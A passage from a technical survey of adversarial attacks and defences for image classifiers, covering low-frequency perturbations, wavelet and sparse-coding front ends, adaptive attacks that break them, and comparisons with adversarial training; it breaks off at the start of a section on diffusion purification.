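One of the modified attacks, the boundary attack, needs only the predicted label. It starts from a heavily distorted image that the network already gets wrong. At each step it adds random noise, moves slightly towards the original image, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. The modified version draws its noise from the low DCT frequencies only. On ImageNet photographs, this cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128, with success defined as a root-mean-square change of at most 8 grey levels.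 Another attack estimates the gradient by comparing the loss on many noisy copies of the image. When it had to produce a chosen wrong label, low-frequency noise cut the median from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

The difference was larger when the network had a preprocessor. Against JPEG at quality 75, and against rounding each colour channel to 3 bits, the original boundary attack made no progress in 30,000 queries. The low-frequency version reduced the average change to about 8 grey levels with the same number of queries, without information about which preprocessor was used. The preprocessors still helped the defender, because the same attack typically needed only about 1,100 queries to get that far without one.

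Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested how much restricting perturbations to low frequencies hinders an attacker with access to gradients. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on an undefended ResNet-50 with different low-frequency limits. The pixel changes below are root-mean-square values, converted from the mean squared errors they reported.

| Frequencies allowed in each direction | Coefficients the attacker can change | Pixel change, in grey levels | Success rate |
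|---|---|---|---|
| all | 150,528 | 1.3 | 100% |
| lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 2.1 | 100% |
| lowest 1/16 | 588 | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| lowest 1/32 | 147 | 3.2 | 56.0% |

With 1/64 of the coefficients, the attack still always succeeded, and the perturbation was only about 1.6 times as long. Fawzi and colleagues' rule for random subspaces predicts a factor of √64 = 8. In a linear network, such a small increase would require the lowest 1.6% of frequencies to contain roughly 40% of the gradient's energy. The linear theory with random weights predicts that an attacker loses most of the effect by moving to coarse patterns, so it overestimates the defender's protection here.

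A denoiser would have to discard nearly all of an image's coefficients to exploit the last row. An image with 147 coefficients has as much information as a 7-by-7 thumbnail, which is too little to identify most ImageNet classes.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency noise?

Maiya and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations are not mainly high-frequency in larger photographs, and that the belief that they are came mostly from experiments on CIFAR-10. Many people have held this belief, partly because standard perturbations look like fine grain and partly because blurring and JPEG compression seemed to work as defences at first.

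They attacked networks with PGD, computed the gradient of the network's highest class score with respect to the perturbation, and took the DCT of that gradient, averaged over each test set. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved it towards low ones. For ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection with 64-by-64 images, the gradient was already strongest at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated it further.

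They also confined attacks to one frequency at a time, and the results were consistent. High frequencies did the most damage to the normal CIFAR-10 network and low frequencies to the adversarially trained one. These attacks used the sign step, so they did not separate the frequencies perfectly. But the pattern in the gradients was the same under an l2 budget and for another architecture.

The datasets also differ in how much networks depend on the low frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

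Image size cannot fully explain why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give different results. Maiya and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs and retrained the networks, but still did not get the CIFAR-10 pattern. Sharma and colleagues favour image size as the explanation because low-frequency attacks did not help them on CIFAR-10, and they think 32-by-32 images have too narrow a range of frequencies.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, with vision transformers, which cut it into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. The researchers attacked both kinds of network and then removed the high frequencies from the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, convolutional networks had almost the same accuracy on attacked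 and clean images after heavy filtering. As the researchers let more frequencies through, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For transformers, accuracy on clean and attacked images already differed by 10 to 20 points at low frequencies.

Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively protect convolutional networks. Their peak of about 40% is weak evidence for this, especially since the attacker hadn't prepared for the filter.

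Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, filtered only the perturbation. They ran 40 steps of PGD on ImageNet with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), then added either the low or the high frequencies of the perturbation back to the unfiltered photograph.

| Network | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
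| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S (convolutional) | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| T2T-ViT-24 (modified transformer) | 82.2% | 77.7% | 8.2% | 0.2% |

The low band contains only 2% of the frequencies and the high band 73%, so comparing networks within a column is safer than using the two columns to compare coarse and fine patterns. The plain transformers resist high-frequency perturbations much better than the convolutional networks do, but ViT-L/16 loses 29 points when the perturbation is confined to the lowest 2% of frequencies. A denoiser that removes fine detail therefore helps a plain transformer less. The modified transformer, which first merges neighbouring patches in a way that helps it learn edges and lines, behaves like a convolutional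 network, so knowing that a network is a transformer is not enough to predict which frequencies it is weak against.

Other studies disagree even about a single network, ResNet-50. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) used an attack that shifts the phases of an image's Fourier waves. The changes were mostly at high frequencies on ResNet-50 and mostly at low frequencies on the other models. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), which used DeepFool, instead reports changes at low frequencies for ResNet-50 and across the whole spectrum for a transformer. The choice of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reviews more of these contradictory findings and treats the question as open.

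Studies agree more about the effect of adversarial training. Chen and colleagues swapped frequency bands between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. Middle and high frequencies did most of the damage to a normally trained network, while low and middle frequencies did most of the damage to an adversarially trained one. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites several earlier studies in which adversarial training left networks more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. This limits the benefit of combining adversarial training with a wavelet or low-pass denoiser, because both protect mainly against fine patterns.

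However, Maiya and colleagues trained networks against perturbations confined to low frequencies, and these networks resisted low-frequency attacks. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, giving low frequencies more weight in training generally improved robustness but reduced accuracy on clean images.

### Visibility at the same budget

Sharma and colleagues found that unconstrained perturbations at 16/255 were imperceptible, but that low-frequency ones were visible when n was 128 or less. The low-frequency perturbations made the pictures look blotchy, though a standing woman was still recognisable. Both kinds had the same pixel budget, so the l-infinity norm is a poor measure of what people notice. *It Is All About Data* likewise reports that people are generally more sensitive to changes at low frequencies than at high ones.

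Maiya and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on the larger datasets. Their main ImageNet experiments used a budget of 4/255, a quarter of what Sharma and colleagues used, which probably explains why the two groups disagree. Both groups judged visibility by looking at example images and did not measure how often viewers noticed a change.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that a defender who cares only about invisible perturbations might be able to use a network that relies on low frequencies instead of adversarial training. The Carlini–Wagner results make this doubtful, because low-frequency changes of about 2 grey levels fooled an undefended network every time, and Guo, Frank and Weinberger describe these changes as imperceptible.

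An attacker who knows that the denoiser uses wavelets can also put some of the perturbation in the fine coefficients along strong edges, which thresholding keeps. This is less conspicuous than blotches, because fine changes are harder to spot along an edge than in a clear sky.

### When the restriction does not help the attacker

Low-frequency perturbations can get past particular defences, but they are not a stronger attack in general. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, they did worse than unconstrained perturbations against the normally trained network, both when the attacker had its gradients and when the perturbations came from other normally trained networks. Against the adversarially trained network, they helped when the attacker had only one step or needed the network to output a chosen label. However, they did not help when the attacker needed a chosen label and had no access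 to the defended network. When the attacker had ten steps and any wrong label would do, unconstrained perturbations did at least as well.

On CIFAR-10, every reduction in the number of frequencies weakened the attack. At a budget of 8/255 against an adversarially trained network, the attack's success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 by 32 frequencies to 46.4% with 16 by 16 and 26.5% with 4 by 4. The network misclassified 12.9% of images before any attack, and the success rates appear to include those errors.

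Raju and Lipasti had mixed results when they attacked their own defence this way. *BlurNet* (2019) protects a traffic-sign classifier against stickers on stop signs by blurring the output of the network's first layer. They tested each version on 40 images and reported the success rate for the wrong label that was easiest to produce. Against a 5-by-5 blur, confining the sticker pattern to 16 by 16 DCT frequencies raised that rate from 47.5% to 75%, but the length of the perturbation relative to the image also rose, from 0.19 to 0.54. Against a 7-by-7 blur, the same limit lowered the rate from 30% to 20%. A tighter limit of 8 by 8 frequencies gave only 35%, which is two more images than with no limit.

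Against this defence, an attacker who may change every pixel does not need to restrict the perturbation to the coefficients the denoiser keeps. Raju and Lipasti also ran ten steps of ordinary PGD at 8/255, and it succeeded on every image against every version of the defence.

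## Learned dictionaries, sparse coding and randomised transforms

A fixed transform passes on whatever part of a perturbation lands in the coefficients it keeps. Researchers have tried to address this by learning the transform's patterns from data, rounding the kept coefficients, adding randomness, or moving the selection step inside the network. One such front end has a robust accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with its designers' own attacks. This is about five points below adversarial training on the same network. When independent researchers attacked two related defences, neither did better than no defence.

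### Overcomplete dictionaries

An orthonormal basis has exactly as many patterns as the image has pixel values. An overcomplete dictionary has more. Its patterns, called atoms, have length one but cannot all be perpendicular, so the same image has many possible descriptions. Sparse coding chooses among them by finding the list of coefficients z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of the matrix D are the atoms. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a rougher picture.

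If D is an orthonormal basis, the problem splits into a separate one for each coefficient, and the solution is soft thresholding at λ. Wavelet shrinkage is therefore a special case of sparse coding.

Extra atoms can make the code sparser. For the two-pixel image x = (3, 3) with λ = 1, the best code using only the single-pixel atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (2, 2), with an objective value of 5. Adding a third atom, (1, 1)/√2, allows the code (0, 0, 3.24), which has one nonzero coefficient instead of two and lowers the objective to 3.74.

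A computer can learn the atoms from clean training images. It alternates between finding the best codes for the current dictionary and the best dictionary for the current codes, since each is easy to find when the other is fixed. *Denoising Dictionary Learning Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) uses a learned dictionary to denoise MNIST and CIFAR-10 images before passing them to each of five network architectures. It argues that a redundant dictionary is more flexible than a basis and gives a more compact description.

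The redundancy can also make the code unstable, because many atoms in the dictionary resemble each other and a small change to the image can replace one with another. Orthonormal patterns avoid this problem because they are not similar enough to substitute for each other.

### A gap that keeps unused atoms out

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, worked out when such replacements are impossible. Their model computes an image's sparse code and applies a linear classifier to that code. They limit the perturbation's Euclidean length to at most ν.

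Their condition uses the residual r = x − Dz, the part of the image that the code does not capture. At the best code, |d_i·r| equals λ for every atom d_i in use and is at most λ for every other atom. The difference λ − |d_i·r| measures how far an unused atom is from entering the code. The encoder gap τ_s is the (s + 1)-th smallest of these differences, so all but s of the atoms have a difference of at least τ_s.

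A perturbation of length ν changes d_i·x by at most ν, because the atom has length one. Sulam and colleagues prove that the reconstruction Dz also moves by at most ν, so d_i·r changes by at most 2ν. If

τ_s > 2ν,

those distant atoms therefore stay out of the code, and it never uses more than the other s.

In the two-pixel example, the residual is (0.71, 0.71). Each single-pixel atom has an inner product of 0.71 with it, so the gap is 0.29, and no perturbation shorter than 0.146 can bring either atom into the code. The shortest perturbation that does so has a length of 0.41, nearly three times the guaranteed minimum.

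The label also depends on how far the coefficients move. Let η_s measure how much small groups of atoms overlap, from 0 for perpendicular atoms to 1 for redundant ones. The code then moves by at most ν/√(1 − η_s), and the label cannot change as long as

ν ≤ min{τ_s/2, ρ√(1 − η_s)/c},

where ρ is the lead of the top class over the runner-up and c is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. A defender can compute a slightly stricter version from the clean image alone, without running any attack.

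This condition is more realistic than Marzi and colleagues' condition for the fixed front end, which requires an exactly sparse image with large non-zero coefficients. An approximately sparse image can meet it, and the code may change among the s permitted atoms. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The certified budgets are small, however. A gap cannot exceed λ, so the certified radius cannot exceed λ/2, which is 0.10 and 0.15 for the two MNIST models tested. The theory assumes images scaled to a length of at most one. For a digit of length 10 before scaling, these limits correspond to changing every pixel by 0.036 and 0.054 on the 0-to-1 scale, whereas the wavelet experiments on digits used budgets of 0.1 to 0.3. Most images get a smaller radius than the limit because the gap is below λ or the classifier's lead is small. Raising λ raises the limit but removes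 more of the image.

On 200 test digits, the share of images correctly classified and certified was comparable to randomised smoothing's, which certifies an image by classifying many noisy copies of it. The sparse coding certificate takes much less computation and has no chance of error. But the MNIST models have only 256 atoms for 784 pixels, so they aren't overcomplete, and the training penalises overlap between atoms. They are closer to soft thresholding in a learned orthonormal system than to the dictionaries of many overlapping atoms used in the defences below.

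For an l-infinity attacker, ν must be ε√N, so at a fixed ε the gap must grow with the square root of the number of pixels.

### Rounding the kept coefficients

*Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs* (2020) uses rounding to remove the part of a perturbation that would otherwise pass through with large coefficients. The front end divides the output w·x of each filter w by ‖w‖₁, so an l-infinity attacker can change the result by at most ε. If the results on clean images always fall into clusters more than 2ε apart, rounding each result to the nearest cluster removes the perturbation completely.

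Ordinary filters produce no such clusters, so the training has to create them. It takes three stages of 20 passes through the data:

1. A penalty pushes the normalised outputs away from zero, where they initially bunch up.
2. A second penalty pushes them away from two cutoffs, c and −c, towards −1, 0 and 1.
3. The filters stay fixed, the rounding starts, and the rest of the network adapts to it.

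The table gives accuracy on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format. The attack is PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts, and it replaces the derivative of the rounding with the identity.

| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 0.1% |
| Polarising front end | 99.1% | 70.8% | 87.3% | 44.5% |
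| Adversarial training | 97.5% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 74.1% |

Gopalakrishnan's fixed wavelet front end kept only 13% accuracy on digits at ε = 0.3, so rounding seems to help a lot, though the two experiments used different networks. However, the learned filters look like single pixels, so on digits the defence is roughly the same as the known method of rounding each pixel to black or white. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a budget of 0.3, an attacker can flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, which in a digit are mostly at the edges of strokes.

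Pixel brightness in photographs does not fall into natural clusters. Suppose a defender rounds pixels to eight values, each covering a range of 32 grey levels, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. If brightness is evenly spread, 44% of pixels lie close enough to a cutoff for the attacker to switch them, and each switch changes the rounded value by 32 grey levels, four times the attacker's limit. Rounding to fewer values would expose fewer pixels but preserve less detail. The paper leaves polarising patterns for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as an open problem.

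### The sparse coding front end

The same group then combined rounding with an overcomplete dictionary. The front end in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* processes a CIFAR-10 image as follows:

1. Cut the image into 225 overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each with 48 colour values.
2. Compute the inner product of each patch with each of 500 learned atoms.
3. Keep the 15 largest in absolute value for each patch, and set the other 485 to zero.
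4. Set a kept coefficient to zero if it is below 3ε‖d‖₁, where d is its atom. Replace each remaining one with its sign times ‖d‖₁.
5. Feed the result to a small convolutional network, the decoder, which turns it back into an array the size of the image. An ordinary classifier labels this array.

The front end uses sparse coding only to learn the atoms. At test time it takes inner products with them, which is faster than solving the sparse coding minimisation problem. The designers train the decoder and classifier together on clean images, and the decoder does not have to reproduce the input image.

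An attack can move a coefficient by at most ε‖d‖₁, so it cannot turn a positive output into a negative one. It can only switch outputs on or off, by pushing a coefficient across the threshold or changing which 15 coefficients are largest.

The threshold is fairly high. For an atom that compares two equal halves of a patch, it removes any contrast below 6ε, or 48 grey levels at ε = 8/255. An attacker can raise or lower the contrast by 16 grey levels, and so can control whether contrasts between 32 and 64 are kept or removed. The attacker can also exploit the selection of the top 15 coefficients, because with ten times as many atoms as dimensions, the 15th and 16th largest are often nearly equal.

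All the defences in the next table use the same 32-layer residual network. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Both adversarially trained networks were trained only against l-infinity attacks at 8/255. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

| Defence | No attack | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.6 | l1, 30 |
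|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sparse coding front end | 85.5% | 37.3% | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 42.0% | 52.1% | 20.0% |
| TRADES | 75.2% | 42.9% | 51.4% | 21.2% |

The front end beats both rival defences on clean images and against the two kinds of attack they were not trained on, but loses by about five points at the perturbation budget used in their training. This is a very good result for a defence trained without adversarial examples, if the numbers prove correct.

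The designers tried hard to break their own defence. They used a smooth curve in place of the derivative of the rounding, which worked better than the identity, and passed gradients through the 30 largest coefficients instead of 15, so that the attack could take account of coefficients just outside the selection. They also varied the number of steps and restarts:

| Attack on the front end at 8/255 | Accuracy |
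|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, 1 start | 57.1% |
| 40 steps, 10 starts | 46.9% |
| 40 steps, 10 starts, gradients through the top 30 | 44.6% |
| 40 steps, 100 starts | 38.4% |
| 40 steps, 100 starts, gradients through the top 30 | 37.3% |

As with the wavelet front end on digits, adding restarts lowers accuracy much more than adding steps, which suggests that the gradients guide the attack poorly. Going from 10 starts to 100 lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, so the true robust accuracy could be well below 37%.

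Attacks that only query the model looked weak by comparison. One that estimates gradients by changing one pixel at a time succeeded on only 7 of 100 images, because a single pixel rarely switches any output. The designers acknowledge that the attack is therefore unsuitable and that its failure does not show the defence is secure.

### When the direct attack is the weaker one

An earlier version of the front end shows how misleading a direct attack can be. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) kept the 50 largest coefficients per patch, then randomly dropped each with 95% probability, leaving an average of 2.5 before thresholding. The system averaged its output over ten random draws. They expected that the random dropping would probably remove a coefficient the attacker had pushed into the top 50, and that the classifier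 would learn to cope with missing coefficients.

Their direct attack differentiated through the whole system, using a smooth substitute for the rounding and averaging over 40 random draws per step. They also built a second network with the same encoder but a decoder trained to reproduce the image, attacked it, and tested the perturbed images on the original system. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including those for versions with one component removed and the rest retrained.

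| Version | No attack | Direct attack | Attack through the sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.1% | 61.3% | 39.5% |
| Without thresholding and rounding | 81.7% | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Without random dropping | 76.9% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Without the top-50 selection | 65.7% | 23.4% | 30.0% |

The sibling attack more than halved the accuracy of the version without random dropping. The direct attack had almost no effect on it, and judged by that attack alone it would be by far the most robust classifier in the table. Likewise, thresholding and rounding add only 1.6 points under the stronger attack, compared with 23 under the direct one, because most of their apparent benefit came from spoiling the attacker's gradients.

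The sibling attack works because its decoder returns something close to the original picture, so the attacker can treat the encoder and decoder together as the identity, as BPDA does with JPEG. The real decoder returns something quite different from the picture, and applying the same approximation directly to that decoder left accuracy at 79.5%.

To their credit, Bakiskan and colleagues found and published the attack that lowered their own result by 22 points. They also tested the defence on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 160 by 160 pixel images. At 8/255 it scored 65.5%, compared with 53.3% for adversarial training and 59.5% for TRADES. Larger photographs are sparser for their size, so some improvement over CIFAR-10 is plausible. But Imagenette has fewer than 10,000 training images, which may limit adversarial training, and the attack used only one start.

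### Keeping the largest activations inside a network

k-winners-take-all applies the top-K rule to the network's own layers. In each layer it keeps a fixed share of the largest outputs, for example 10%, and sets the rest to zero. Its designers wanted the discontinuities. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the gradient at one point gives little information about the loss nearby. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 13.1% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

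Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-attacked this defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Plotting the loss along a random direction showed flat stretches broken by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. To smooth out these jumps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image, with a noise standard deviation equal to the whole perturbation budget. With this change, 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training.

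The second figure means that the defence had made adversarial training almost useless. The discontinuities had severely weakened the attacks used in training, so the training never included strong adversarial examples.

The sparse coding front end also selects the largest coefficients and rounds them, and its result likewise depends heavily on random restarts. Its designers tried averaging gradients, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but they averaged over 40 points within a single step of 1/255. The attack on k-winners-take-all used 500 times as many points over a region at least eight times as wide, and it would be a good independent test of the front end.

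MeanSparse, proposed in 2024, makes a much smaller change to an adversarially trained network. When an internal feature's value is close to that feature's average, the method replaces it with the average. If the average is 2.0 and the cutoff is 0.3, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0 while 2.5 stays as it is. This is hard thresholding centred on the average instead of zero. The rationale is that small deviations matter little for accuracy on clean images but give an attacker many places to hide a perturbation.

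MeanSparse raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.07% to 72.08% when applied to the leading network on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from adversarial training, and the gain amounts to about 100 of the 10,000 test images. RobustBench runs its standard attacks in much the same way on every network, so it is unclear from these results whether the gain would survive an attack designed for MeanSparse. The operator removes small deviations, which then have no gradient, and this could hinder standard attacks without making the network more robust. An easy check is to compute perturbations on the network without the operator, which is nearly the same function, and try them on the modified version. Tramèr and colleagues note that transferred attacks can be strong in exactly this situation. It is best to treat the gain as unproven until such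 tests reproduce it.

### Changes to a few pixels

Sparsity gives much stronger guarantees when the attacker can change only a few pixels, even if it can change them by any amount. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) presents an algorithm that approximates the Fourier transform of a nearly sparse signal after an attacker has corrupted a limited number of its entries. The algorithm also works for the cosine transform and several others. It uses ideas from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from incomplete or corrupted measurements.

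A simplified case shows why recovery is possible. Suppose the image is a sum of K Fourier waves and the attacker changes t pixels. A defender could be misled only if a different sum of K waves, with a different set of t changes, gave the same attacked image. The difference between the two pictures would then be a sum of at most 2K waves that is zero outside 2t pixels. But waves spread out. Each has a size of 1/√N at every pixel, so if the difference has length one, no pixel in it can exceed √(2K/N). The squares of its 2t non-zero pixels then add up to at most 4Kt/N. They have to add up to one, so if

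4Kt < N,

there is no second explanation, and the defender can in principle recover the picture exactly. With K/N = 2%, this covers any change to up to 12 pixels, whatever the size of the image.

The argument fails for an l-infinity attack, which changes every pixel, so t = N. The attacker can add a faint wave of the same kind as those that make up the picture. The result also has a sparse description, and no algorithm can tell whether the wave was there originally. For dense noise, compressed sensing usually guarantees only that the recovery error is at most some multiple of the noise's length, so the recovered picture may be no closer to the clean one than the attacked picture was.

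To defend against few-pixel changes, the patterns should spread over the whole image, so that a picture built from only a few patterns cannot look like a few altered pixels. The finest Haar wavelets suit defence against l-infinity attacks because they are so localised, but this would make them a poor choice against few-pixel changes.

Even in the favourable case, recovering a signal does not guarantee that the classifier will label it correctly. Bafna and colleagues tested their defence against two few-pixel attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and against adversarial patches on ImageNet. On MNIST they reported over 75% accuracy with up to 55 changed pixels. Tramèr and colleagues doubted this result, because changing 25 pixels can change which digit people see. They also noted that the original tests used adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier.

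The defence repeatedly keeps the largest cosine coefficients and rebuilds the image, and every step has a usable derivative. Tramèr and colleagues implemented it as part of the network and attacked the whole system with the few-pixel version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, against about 15 for an undefended network. This is consistent with the theory, because digits are only approximately sparse in cosine waves, and an error that counts as small in a recovery theorem can still change the label.

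### Low-rank reconstruction and scattering

ME-Net relies on a different kind of simplicity, low rank. A matrix has low rank if it is a sum of a few products of a column and a row. ME-Net deletes random pixels and fills them in by treating the image as such a matrix. This is intended to preserve the picture, because it has this structure, and remove the perturbation, because it looks like noise.

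An adaptive attacker can give the perturbation the same structure. For a 256-by-256 image, random changes of ±ε have no component much larger than 32ε. An attacker can instead choose a sign for every row and every column, and change each pixel by ε times the product of its two signs. The resulting perturbation is the product of one column and one row, so it has a single component, of size 256ε. Deleting pixels does not remove it, because the reconstruction recovers the pattern from the remaining pixels along with the picture.

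ME-Net is one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. Its designers had reported their best results when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues use ME-Net and k-winners-take-all to illustrate the danger of training against an attack too weak to find adversarial examples reliably. They found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

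The scattering transform, another front end built from wavelets, averages the absolute values of an image's wavelet coefficients over a neighbourhood. It also applies wavelets to the absolute values to recover some of the detail that averaging loses. The output changes little when an object shifts slightly, and fine perturbations partly average out.

With suitably scaled wavelets, the transform never increases the Euclidean distance between two images, but this is a weak guarantee of robustness. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 at every pixel has a Euclidean length of 1.74, and the transform may keep nearly all of it if the perturbation consists of broad changes in brightness, which averaging preserves.

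Some defenders add random noise to the features after the transform. Noise with standard deviation σ moves the features by about σ in any one direction, while an attacker may be able to move them by up to 1.74 in the direction that matters most. Masking the largest such shift would require σ of about 1.74 for every feature. If there are as many features as pixel values, that noise has an L2 norm of about 96, more than three times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. With less noise, an attacker can still use EOT to find a useful direction.

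## How adversarial training, diffusion purifiers and randomised smoothing compare

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best adversarially trained networks classify a little over 70% of attacked images correctly, and adding wavelets has hardly changed that. Diffusion purifiers, which add random noise to an image and remove it with a learned model of what images look like, once seemed to do about as well, but their robust accuracy fell to about 42% when attackers computed exact gradients. Randomised smoothing gives provable robustness, but only to much smaller perturbations. It is also the only defence here that restores the setting of classical denoising theory, because the defender adds the noise.

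### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_{‖e‖∞ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + e, y) ],

where E is the average over training images x with labels y. PGD approximates the inner maximum. Each training step attacks a batch of images using the current weights, then changes the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The attack therefore keeps up with the network, unlike a fixed collection of adversarial examples.

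The linear case shows why it is hard for a fixed transform to beat adversarial training. With y = ±1 and score w·x, the worst perturbation lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training shrinks any weight that adds more to this penalty than it contributes to the right answer. Putting a fixed projection P_K in front only changes the weights from w to P_K w. Adversarial training could reach those weights without the projection, so the projection cannot improve the best achievable value of the objective, although it might help when training images are scarce. The argument does not cover a front end that selects different coefficients for each image, but in Gopalakrishnan's CIFAR-10 experiment, such a front end added only 0.39 points to adversarial training.

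Most published figures now come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, including two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and one that only queries the model. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench ranking, with robust accuracies from 43.21% for a fast method published in 2020 to 70.69% for a network from 2023. MeanSparse reached 72.08%. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a lower range, 27% to 64%, perhaps because it covers different networks. It reports that their accuracy on clean images is 82% to 94%, substantially lower even compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

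Strong results no longer require a very large network or a computationally heavy attack at every training step. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with a fast form of adversarial training. With fast methods, the network sometimes learns to resist the weak attack used in training but suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. This happened in half of the runs of the underlying method, but in none of four runs with an added safeguard.

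On ImageNet the usual perturbation budget is 4/255. Wang and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained networks with ten steps of PGD, using photographs that all the networks under comparison had labelled correctly. The attack succeeded on 14.2% of the photographs for a ConvNeXt-B, 32.2% for a ResNet-50, 32.4% for a Swin-B transformer and 42.0% for a ViT-B transformer. Accuracy over all photographs would be lower, because this selection leaves out the hard ones. For example, an older adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores 62.4% on clean images and 33.2% under attack.

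### Adding wavelets or a denoiser to adversarial training

Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, put a Haar transform after the last residual block of a wide residual network. The layer takes the mean of the four types of coefficient (the local average and the three kinds of detail). They also tested three wavelet-based networks without adversarial training. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, their accuracies were 9.9%, 23.1% and 24.4%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 50.1% for one with standard adversarial training.

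The new layer made almost no difference. Under a strong version of PGD that aims at specific wrong labels, the network scored 51.77%, against 51.55% for a similar adversarially trained network without wavelets. The standard deviations across runs were 0.13 and 0.24 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The layer is also simpler than it looks. If a 2-by-2 block has the values a and b in its top row and c and d below, the four Haar coefficients are

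(a + b + c + d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2.

They add up to 2a, and dividing by four gives a/2. The layer therefore keeps one value in four, halves it and discards the other three. It does no denoising, so even a real gain would be little evidence that wavelet denoising works.

Putting a denoiser in front of an adversarially trained network can make it much less robust. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested three learned denoisers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and attacked the denoiser and classifier together. The classifiers came from standard adversarial training or its variant TRADES.

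| Denoiser in front | Standard adversarial training, PGD | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| APE-G | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| HGD (Liao and colleagues' denoiser) | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| NRP | 13.7% | 18.5% |
| Jointly trained | 41.7% | 43.3% |

The denoisers were trained to undo attacks on the classifier alone, and nothing in that training made them hard to attack. Under an adaptive attack, they amplified the perturbation, increasing the average distance from the clean image from 7.51 to 18.68. Soft thresholding in an orthonormal basis never increases the distance between two images. This is an advantage of wavelets, although a classifier may still do worse on smoothed images if it wasn't trained on any.

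In the last row, the denoiser was trained on attacks against the whole system while the classifier stayed fixed. This repaired nearly all of the damage, but the system did no better than it did without a denoiser. Zhou and colleagues also trained a denoiser and classifier together, then moved the denoiser to three other adversarially trained classifiers. Under PGD, one gained 0.6 points and the other two lost 0.7 and 0.3.

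### Diffusion purification

A diffusion purifier needs no retraining of the classifier. It first mixes the image x, attacked or not, with Gaussian noise z:

x_t = √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·z.

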